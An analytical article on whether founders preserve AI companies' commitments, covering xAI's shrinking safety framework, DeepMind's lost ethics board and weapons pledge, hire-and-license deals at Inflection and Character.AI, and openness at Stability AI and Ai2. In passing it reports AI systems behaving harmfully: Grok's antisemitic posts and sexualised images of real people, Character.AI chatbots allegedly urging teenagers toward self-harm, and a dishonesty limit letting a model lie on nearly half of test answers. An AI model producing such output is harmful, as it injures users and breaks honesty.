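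TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* reports that two former employees told The Verge that colleagues had become disillusioned with xAI's disregard for safety. One of them said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". At least one of the two had left before the February exits, so if they are right, the safety team had lost its influence while Ba was still nominally leading it. Musk replied that "Everyone's job is safety", as quoted in MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). OpenAI gave a similar defense when it merged its safety teams into research, but it also named the executive responsible. Without such a person at xAI, it is hard to see who would insist on delaying a launch that Musk wanted.

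Devin Kim, an engineer, says in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He feared that Grok would encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

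These are one side's claims, and xAI and SpaceX had not commented when the report appeared. The month before Kim left, xAI had written that staff could report breaches of its safety rules anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". Kim may not have used that channel for his complaints, but if a court accepts his account, the policy did little to protect the people most likely to need it.

### The abandoned public purpose

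Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's progress every year and required xAI to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

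xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to Nevada records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own founding purpose. Kosic had just left or was about to, and the other ten co-founders were still there. None of them seems to have objected in public.

xAI's filing to end its benefit corporation status was public, but it went largely unnoticed for about a year, until 2025. Lawyers in Musk's own litigation were still calling xAI a benefit corporation in May 2025. By contrast, Anthropic's critics noticed its rewritten safety policy at once.

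### Four versions of a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI and other developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI met that deadline with a draft that, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, "largely consisted of placeholders". The draft used letters in place of numbers for every limit, such as "X%", and applied only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). xAI also promised an update within three months. The watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out that xAI missed that deadline, 10 May 2025, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). xAI published the final version on 20 August.

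| | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 | Version of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on dangerous answers | Blank for six tests, with example figures | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | No figure |
| Limit on dishonesty | Blank, with "<50%" as an example | Fewer than 1 in 2 answers on a test of lying | No figure |
| If a running system makes a catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |
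| Thieves that security should stop | Motivated non-state groups | Motivated non-state groups | Also insiders and state-backed groups |
| Risks covered | Malicious use and loss of control | Malicious use and loss of control | Also harmful manipulation |

Some of the draft's example limits would have been hard to meet. One was a score below 65% on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored 82.2% on it, so xAI would have had to remove or suppress some of what Grok knew. In the final version, xAI (2025) instead measured how often Grok answered forbidden questions. This is arguably more relevant because it tests whether the safeguards work, but xAI used its own questions, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

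The dishonesty limit was so loose that xAI could release a model that lied almost half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, called the limits "near-meaningless" and noted that xAI had not said whether it met the limit on dangerous answers. The post also objected that xAI was treating coding agents as exempt from the honesty test, although the framework made no such exception. If so, xAI was breaking its own rule, not just revising it.

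xAI revised the framework in December 2025 to comply with a new Californian law. xAI (2025) kept both limits and adopted the law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Its earlier definition had started at a hundred deaths. Ba was still there, and the company said it planned to add more limits.

In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) removed its two numerical thresholds. The document mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for them, and it includes none of the tests named in the earlier versions. In other ways it is stricter. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company also acknowledges that leading models can already give attackers meaningful help with hacking, whereas in 2025 it said its own models were weaker than a human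 professional. The new framework covers more dangers, but outsiders are less likely to catch xAI breaking it.

### Grok's posts and images

In July 2025, xAI had to change Grok after it praised Hitler and published antisemitic posts on X. That same month, the company released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Musk had previously called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but his concern did not lead xAI to publish this routine document.

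There was more warning before the second incident, with reports by May 2025 that Grok would remove the clothing from photographs of women if users asked. Late that year users flooded X with sexualised images of real people, some allegedly of children. Former staff put the total at more than a million, according to TechCrunch's summary of The Verge's report. The Decoder reported that xAI let this continue for weeks and backed down only under pressure from the authorities. xAI says it has since blocked such images.

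### The dates and the departures

| Date | What happened | Co-founders left besides Musk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI gives up its benefit-corporation status | 10 or 11 |
| February 2025 | It publishes a draft framework with blank limits | 10 |
| May 2025 | It misses its deadline for the final version | 9 |
| July 2025 | Grok publishes antisemitic posts; xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report | 9 |
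| August 2025 | xAI publishes a framework with two numerical limits | 8 |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Grok produces sexualised images for weeks | 8, then 7 |
| June 2026 | xAI removes both numerical limits | None |

Only the last change came after the co-founders had left. It is the best evidence in this case that colleagues restrain a founder, since the numerical limits survived a revision while Ba was there and disappeared within five months of his exit. But in those months SpaceX also became xAI's owner and listed its shares, and shareholders and regulators can sue over a precise published limit. xAI rewrote the framework around the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as well. Any of these changes could explain why the limits disappeared, even if Ba's departure had no effect.

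The earlier events show that having most of the co-founders present was not enough to protect xAI's commitments, but the co-founders may still have made a difference. Ba may have argued for the limits in August 2025 or prevented something worse, though neither he nor Musk has said so. The case also involves only one founder, whose promises were modest. xAI's aim of understanding the universe is so broad that almost nothing the company did could violate it.

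Musk's votes protected him from removal by colleagues. xAI had no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust, and Musk also controlled the company formed by the merger. Outside investors did not restrain him much either. Before the listing, WIRED reported, several AI safety groups warned in a letter that xAI's safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company, but the share sale went ahead and set a record.

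Regulators and courts have had more effect. The limits on Grok's images followed pressure from the authorities, and Californian law prompted the broader definition of catastrophe. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies had ignored warnings from staff. It also sued Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), and his voting control is no defence against that claim.

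## When a larger company buys the lab or hires its founders

Most founders who sell their lab get a new boss, as Demis Hassabis did when Google bought DeepMind. Elon Musk did not when xAI and SpaceX merged, because he controlled both. In a hire-and-license deal, the founders also get a new boss, but they leave their start-up and its promises behind. Microsoft made such a deal with the chatbot company Inflection in March 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August. Larger companies have since turned to open-model developers too. Nvidia bought Hugging Face, and Microsoft hired from the nonprofit Ai2.

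### The terms DeepMind's founders won

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating, and he wasn't desperate to sell. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which is based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control.

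TIME reported that the founders got Google to promise never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also negotiated a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI DeepMind built. Hodson's sources said that senior barristers had drafted the agreement and that all three founders sat on the board. One source considered the agreement solid legal protection. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it, and the names of the board's members were secret.

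A contract is usually harder to escape than a policy, but this one covered only AGI, which nobody had built, so it gave the founders no say over the ordinary models Google wanted to sell. The people with the most reason to enforce it now worked for Google. According to TIME, the board met only once before Google replaced it with a company-wide AI policy. It is unclear what became of the contract.

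DeepMind's health division was an early test of the founders' other assurances. Suleyman had set it up in 2016 to build software that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse, and he wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google took over the division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not let Google use the data in other products. Google may have kept Suleyman's promise as he worded it, but he could no longer guarantee that it would.

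### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

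Hassabis had some bargaining power because many of his researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, which would not have wanted to lose them to Facebook or Apple. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed that year for its services came from other Alphabet companies. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, noted that Google paid for those losses and badly wanted some income in return. If Hassabis had left with his best scientists, he would have needed someone else to cover losses on that scale.

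*Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says that Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, was the most eager of its leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. He left DeepMind for a job at Google more than a year before its talks with Google ended. His absence may have weakened DeepMind's side, but it is hard to see why Google would have given up control of an expensive subsidiary even if he had stayed.

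In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined division. He now led many more researchers and was responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT. He gained power within Google as DeepMind lost independence, which may have made the loss easier to accept. He told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn.

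Competition with ChatGPT helps explain the merger, but it cannot explain Alphabet's refusal in 2021, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Ownership explains the refusal better, since Alphabet had bought the lab and had no obligation to let it go.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its best-known promise on military AI because of pressure from its own staff, not from DeepMind's founders. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles listing applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

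These principles were weaker than what DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014. They did not rule out military customers, and they let Google build potentially harmful technology if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's models through its cloud services, whose customers included Israel's defence ministry. In May that year nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the total, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to end military access to its technology. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Three months after the letter, signatories told TIME they had received no meaningful response.

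On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, identified the missing passage from screenshots of the old page. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, presented the new principles in a blog post and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The post did not mention the deleted promises, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). The two men also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI, according to another Fortune article.

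Google's old principles ruled out technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In its new ones, Google promises appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with the same widely accepted principles, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). An employee could once have pointed to a particular weapons project and said that it broke the rules, but it is much harder to show that oversight was not "appropriate".

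Hassabis obtained the 2014 promise, but in 2025 he publicly defended dropping a weaker one. He may have changed his mind as AI became more important to national security, or he may have signed a decision that Google had already made. Either way, keeping a founder in charge did not preserve the commitment. He still ran the lab in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

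According to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, Google's agreement with the Pentagon excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gave Google no right to veto particular uses. Google's rivals were loosening their limits at about the same time. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that OpenAI and xAI, both run by founders, had signed similar contracts. Anthropic was the one company that refused, and in response the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

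#### The union campaign

DeepMind's London staff are now trying to regain some of what the founders lost. The Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members at the lab had voted in spring 2026 to back a bid for recognition. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the UK's conciliation service. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), an account of WIRED's reporting, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The committee is the government body that handles such disputes. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

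Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December staff expected to vote soon, and that the union would represent 1,200 employees, compared with roughly 1,000 in the November report. Winning the vote would not necessarily bring back the pledge. A DeepMind spokesperson said the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian account of the *Guardian*'s reporting. Google could therefore recognise the unions and still decline to negotiate over military contracts, although a recognised union would find it easier to organise protests.

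### How a hire-and-license deal works

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Two years later Microsoft hired him away from it. The press reported unusually full details of what Microsoft paid, so the deal shows how the arrangement works:

1. The larger company offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants, who resign and join it. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees.
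2. It pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. Microsoft paid about $620 million to use Inflection's models. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could go on using the models and selling them to others.
3. It may also pay to avoid a lawsuit. About $30 million more went to Inflection for agreeing not to sue over the hiring.
4. The start-up uses the money to repay investors. Some of Inflection's investors were to get back 1.5 times what they had put in.
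5. The start-up appoints a new chief executive, who has to find work for whoever is left.

Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported the total of about $650 million in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. Silicon UK reported how it was divided between the licence and legal protection in *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. Hu and Varghese of Reuters reported the return to investors and named the venture firm Greylock and the investment firm Dragoneer among the recipients.

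The $650 million payment could not have given every investor 1.5 times their money, because Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion. It would cover that return on only about $433 million. Other investors must have received less or accepted something other than immediate cash. Hoffman wrote that all the investors would have a "good outcome". He was also on Microsoft's board, so he had interests on both sides of the deal.

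The sum was large for what Microsoft formally received. The Decoder pointed out that Inflection's models could not compete with the best and that Microsoft had not bought exclusive rights. It suggested that Microsoft wanted the team without the regulatory trouble of an acquisition. The UK's competition authority still decided that the hiring counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024.

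Regulators mostly ask whether such a deal reduces competition, and they have less reason to ask about the start-up's promises. The larger company would inherit those promises if it bought the start-up outright, but it can ignore them if it only hires the people. A safety commitment that was part of why researchers joined the start-up may no longer apply to their work, even though they have the same boss.

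### Inflection after Suleyman

Inflection's main product was Pi, a personal assistant chatbot for consumers. Sean White, a former Mozilla executive, took over as chief executive and moved the company towards an "AI studio" that would help other businesses train and adapt models. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* noted that few of the researchers who had made Inflection valuable would remain.

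White's appointment coincided with the change of direction but probably did not cause it. Suleyman had told Bloomberg that Inflection struggled to find a viable business model, according to Coinspeaker's *Microsoft to Pay $650M to Inflection AI to License Its Software*. Founders can rarely keep giving away an expensive chatbot once investors doubt that it will make money. This is a selection effect, because the business trouble came before the new leader and the new strategy.

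Inflection was also one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, including to test models before release and protect their weights. The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that has stopped trying to build such models can meet those commitments without doing anything.

In May 2024, two months after its founders left, Inflection's new managers also signed the agreement in Seoul under which xAI and others promised to publish safety frameworks. Inflection does not seem to have published one, though it mostly adapted models for business customers and so had much less to put in a framework than xAI did.

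Inflection was a public benefit corporation under Suleyman. Its deal with Microsoft did not require a change to its charter, because Microsoft bought no shares. Inflection has not announced that it gave up the status, but this is weak evidence that it kept it, since xAI dropped the same status almost unnoticed. Inflection has had little press coverage since 2024, so its later conduct is hard to judge. Its case mainly shows that a safety commitment can become irrelevant without anyone breaking or revoking it.

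### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI is the best example of a hired chief executive tightening a safety rule. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had developed there. It let users create characters and hold long conversations with them. The founders were therefore less cautious than Google, and they had no strict policy on teenagers for a successor to weaken.

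Google hired both men back in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology, in a deal that MEXC's *Gugatan Character AI* put at $2.7 billion. Most of the staff stayed, unlike at Inflection. Dominic Perella, the general counsel, became interim chief executive, and Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, succeeded him as permanent chief executive in June 2025.

| Date | What happened | Time since the founders left |
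|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown attached to one of the chatbots, dies by suicide | Founders still in charge |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues; other families follow | 2 months |
| March 2025 | A user complains to the company about an abusive chatbot that urged self-harm | 7 months |
| Autumn 2025 | Character.AI says under-18s will no longer be able to hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots | About 15 months |
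| January 2026 | The company, its founders and Google agree to settle with Garcia and in four other cases; Kentucky sues | 17 months |
| October 2026 | Character.AI declares bankruptcy | 26 months |

The rule became much stricter after the founders left, but the lawsuits explain this better than the change of leader does. The case is therefore weak evidence against the argument that founders protect a commitment. Garcia sued so soon after the founders left that their successors had little time to show what they would have done without legal pressure. The successors then took another year to exclude teenagers from open-ended chats. If they had believed from the start that these chats were unsafe for children, they could have acted much sooner.

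Some evidence suggests that the earlier measures did not work well. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 the chatbots insulted users, at least some of them children, and encouraged them to starve or injure themselves. The circumstances of the conversations are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The company says it prioritises users' safety. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reported that a journalist could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026. This is consistent with improved safeguards, but a brief test by one adult is weak evidence of how the chatbots treated children over months.

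Besides the lawsuits, Character.AI faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions, and California passed new laws on chatbots that year. When Character.AI announced the limits, it acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

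OpenAI is a rough comparison, because it faced similar lawsuits while a founder was in charge. It added parental controls to ChatGPT but did not bar teenagers from using it. Both companies tightened their rules under legal pressure, which suggests that the pressure mattered more than who was chief executive. Character.AI went further, perhaps because Anand had not designed the product and found it easier to restrict. An explanation at least as likely is that Character.AI sold little besides companionship, the subject of the lawsuits, whereas teenagers also use ChatGPT for homework.

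After Google hired Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, families sued Google along with the two men, alleging that the start-up's chatbots had harmed teenagers. Google has said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing its products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). The parties settled on undisclosed terms, so the cases did not establish how far a company that hires a start-up's founders and licenses its technology is responsible for harm the start-up caused.

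Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had been struggling for revenue and facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Excluding teenagers from its main product probably reduced its revenue, though it is unclear by how much. A buyer could acquire the chatbots and relax the limits on teenagers. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits but generally does not stop a state from enforcing its own laws, so Kentucky's case could still deter a buyer from relaxing the limits.

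## Changes of leader at open-model developers

A commitment to openness is easier to check than Character.AI's limits on teenagers or the computing power OpenAI promised its safety researchers. An open-model developer publishes its models' weights, and sometimes the data and code, so outsiders can compare its releases before and after a change of leader.

How open a model is depends on its licence and on what the developer publishes. People who download a model's weights can run it on their own computers, but the licence determines what they may legally do with it, such as build it into a product they sell. Without the training data and code, researchers can't rebuild the model or trace where its behaviour came from. Many companies that call their models open publish only the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, set a stricter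 standard for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the data, and allows no limits on what people use the system for. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama fall short of that standard, while the Olmo models from the nonprofit Ai2 come close to it or meet it.

A developer can also keep publishing on the same terms but hold back its best model or stop building large ones, and comparing licences alone would not reveal either change. Hugging Face differs slightly because it mainly hosts other developers' models, so its promise is about access to a platform.

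| Developer | Change of leader | Openness before | Openness afterwards | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | The founder resigned in March 2024; a hired chief executive took over in June | Weights published; businesses paid to use newer models | Weights of the main image models published; free for small businesses | Nearly exhausted, then refinanced |
| Ai2 | The hired chief executive left in March 2026 | Weights, data and code published | The same, for smaller or more specialised models | Current work funded; the main funder is reluctant to pay for very large models |
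| Hugging Face | None, but a sale to Nvidia is pending | Open to all developers and chips | The same so far | No reported shortage |
| Meta | The founder stayed; a new head of AI arrived in June 2025 | Weights of most leading models published | A closed model in April 2026, then an open-weight one in August | Plentiful |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | The technical lead resigned in March 2026 | Most weights published; the largest models closed | Weights still published | Plentiful |

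### Stability AI's promise and its bills

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI in 2020. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, and let anyone download it. Mostaque presented Stability as the open alternative to companies such as OpenAI that kept their models private. Businesses could use Stable Diffusion for free if they agreed to avoid a list of harmful uses.

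Stability AI's open-source approach attracted investors. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) drew on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents for *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*. They report that an employee of the hedge fund Coatue wrote to Mostaque about ten days after the first test release, remarking how few developers of large models were truly open-source. Coatue offered to invest within another ten days. It led a $101 million investment with Lightspeed Venture Partners that valued the company at $1 billion.

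Stability had to rent expensive computers to train models that it then gave away. Even before the investment, it had fallen behind on its payments to Amazon. It tried selling an image editor and charging software developers for access, but *Forbes* later reported that it expected to bring in about $11 million in revenue in 2023 and spend about $99 million on computing alone. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Stability did not have a large cloud company as an investor.

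By the end of January 2023 the Coatue partner on Stability's board thought the company needed a new chief executive. Lightspeed later told the company that its cash position was surprising and that recent figures did not match earlier ones. Stability tried and failed to raise money at a valuation of about $4 billion. On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders, calling on Mostaque to step down and the company to explore a sale. Mostaque held a majority of the votes, so Coatue could not vote him out. The investors' recorded complaints were about management and money, not openness, although giving the models away was one reason the company was running out of money.

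Stability began to restrict its models while Mostaque was still in charge. It had trained the first Stable Diffusion on images from a public collection assembled by the nonprofit LAION. The technical paper for SDXL, the successor released in July 2023, mentioned only an internal dataset. In December 2023 Stability introduced paid memberships for businesses using its newer models, at around $20 a month, according to VentureBeat. Larger companies had to negotiate a price.

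### Mostaque's resignation and the licences that followed

Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI and left its board on 23 March 2024. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of the five researchers behind Stable Diffusion, had also left that week. Mostaque wrote that concentrated power in AI was bad for everyone. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*, he thought his shares gave him too much power over the company. He also told Mathews and Garfinkle that other chief executives were better than he was at expanding a business.

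Mostaque was right that nobody could have voted him out, but investors could make his position difficult without votes. Coatue's letter had leaked, and a company that spends far more than it earns can't go on for long once new investors doubt its founder. The Information reported that Stability lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million. Intel had lent it $50 million in late 2023 through a convertible note, which can turn into shares, but this wasn't enough.

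Stability's board appointed its chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and its chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, as interim co-chief executives. Under them, Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, on stricter terms than the original Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists complained about the terms and about the distorted bodies in the new model's pictures. Civitai, a site where people share adapted image models, temporarily banned the model because its licence was unclear.

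On 25 June Stability announced that Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual-effects company Weta Digital, was its new chief executive. Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, became executive chairman. They brought new money, reportedly about $80 million, from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt. Ten days later Stability replaced the licence.

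| Date | Who led Stability | Model or terms | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Mostaque | Stable Diffusion | Free, apart from the prohibited uses |
| December 2023 | Mostaque | Memberships for newer models | About $20 a month; companies with revenue of $1 million or more had to negotiate |
| June 2024 | Wong and Laforte | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | $20 a month for up to 6,000 images; larger users had to negotiate |
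| July 2024 | Akkaraju | Community License, including for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Free below $1 million in annual revenue; a paid licence above that |
| October 2024 | Akkaraju | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | The same |

Under Mostaque's 2023 memberships, a business with revenue below $1 million paid Stability a small subscription. Under Akkaraju, the 2024 licence kept that threshold but charged businesses below it nothing. Stability also published the weights of its largest Stable Diffusion 3.5 model, whereas it had offered the largest version 3 model only as a paid service. Akkaraju, a hired chief executive, loosened terms that had tightened under Mostaque, the founder, and the two interim chief executives, although they were still stricter than in 2022.

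The company's finances fit these dates better than its changes of leader do. Stability charged more when it was nearly out of cash and less once it had new investors. The complaints about Stable Diffusion 3 also mattered, because hobbyists build many of the tools that make Stability's models useful. Akkaraju may deserve some of the credit, but he had been in the job so briefly that staff had probably begun reconsidering the licence before he arrived.

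His influence is easier to see in the choice of customers, although a spokesperson had told Mathews and Garfinkle in March 2024, three months before his appointment, that Stability was concentrating on selling its models to the creative industries. The film director James Cameron joined the board in September 2024. The advertising group WPP invested in 2025, and later that year the company announced partnerships with the games company Electronic Arts and with Universal Music and Warner Music.

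This kind of business may make openness harder to sustain. A record company that licenses its catalogue for training has good reason to object if anyone can download the resulting model. In September 2025 Stability launched Stable Audio 2.5, a music and sound model for businesses, as a paid product and did not publish the weights. It has continued to publish some other models, so whether it publishes a model now depends on the customer.

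After leaving Stability, Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz helped to found Black Forest Labs, which released an image model called FLUX.1 in August 2024. The company published one version for any use and another for non-commercial use. It kept the strongest version private and sold access to it. The three had helped create the most famous open image model and had fresh investment, but a company that earns money only from models has little else to sell.

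### Ai2's successions

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen created in 2014. It has no shareholders and doesn't need to sell its models. Its first chief executive, Oren Etzioni, left in 2022, and Peter Clark, a founding member, was interim chief executive until Ali Farhadi took over in July 2023. Farhadi left in March 2026, and Clark became interim chief executive again.

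The first succession did not weaken Ai2's openness and may have strengthened it. In May 2023, during Clark's first spell, the institute announced that it would build an open language model called OLMo (now Olmo), with 70 billion parameters. When AI2 (2023) announced Farhadi's appointment the following month, he promised a "radical approach to openness" covering data, algorithms and models. Under him the institute published the first Olmo in February 2024 with its training data, its code and snapshots of the model from during training. Two months later it replaced the data's original licence, which had restricted some uses, with a standard open one.

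Under Farhadi, Ai2 kept its promise of openness but did not meet its original ambition for model size. The first Olmo had 7 billion parameters, and the largest version by the time he left had 32 billion. Ai2 also released Tülu 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, but made it by further training one of Meta's Llama models. So cost was already limiting what Ai2 could build from scratch well before the change of leader.

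#### The funder's doubts

Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, on which companies spend billions of dollars a year. Hilf called the cost of building such models openly "extraordinary" and said the board had to consider whether this was the best use of donors' money.

Those donors had changed too. When Farhadi was appointed, Ai2 relied mainly on Allen's company Vulcan, according to GeekWire, but was looking for other funders. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The foundation prefers practical uses of AI to expensive leading models, and is replacing annual funding with a system based on proposals from Ai2.

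The foundation's caution is understandable. Its endowment is smaller than the $5–6 billion that Thinking Machines was trying to raise in September 2026, and Ai2 is only one of the things it could fund. Ai2 has other money, including $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models for science. But that is about $30 million a year, which would not pay for a model to rival the largest commercial ones.

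Hilf said that the institute had funded all its programmes for 2026 and that Farhadi had wanted to be sure of this before leaving. Ai2 was therefore not running out of money, as Stability was. Its funder had money but was reluctant to spend it on what Farhadi most wanted to do, and his departure looks like a result. A successor appointed by the same board will face the same limit, and scientists who most want to build very large open models may not apply.

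Microsoft hired Farhadi along with Hanna Hajishirzi, a language researcher, and Ranjay Krishna, who works on models that handle images as well as text. All three kept their university posts. They joined Mustafa Suleyman's superintelligence team, and Farhadi became a corporate vice-president, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer, left at the same time as Farhadi. Hajishirzi's exit probably hurt the openness programme most, because she led both Olmo and the $152 million project. Microsoft had paid for a licence at Inflection, Suleyman's previous company, but it had little reason to do so at Ai2, whose models are already free to download.

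#### Releases under the interim head

Clark has kept the policy. In an interview Ai2 published on 1 May 2026, he called open models "fundamental to what we do" and argued that they let scientists study how AI systems work. The institute has since released open models for controlling robots and for predicting how objects will move. On 1 December it released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out research tasks. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to the weights, code and data.

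These are smaller or more specialised systems than a general language model. The monthly headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* include no new Olmo language model between April and November. The headlines don't list everything, and two open releases in October appear without names, so the gap is weak evidence that Ai2 has slowed its work on Olmo, though it fits the funder's preferences. Clark argued in May that developers can be open and still work at the frontier, which is more optimistic than Hilf's account of the costs.

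Ai2 does not appear to have named a permanent chief executive. Clark was still interim chief executive in May, and no newsletter headline up to November announces a successor. Hilf said the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience managing a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and acknowledged that few people have all three. Clark's first spell as interim head lasted about ten months, so a long search would not be unusual for the institute.

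### Hugging Face and Nvidia's promises

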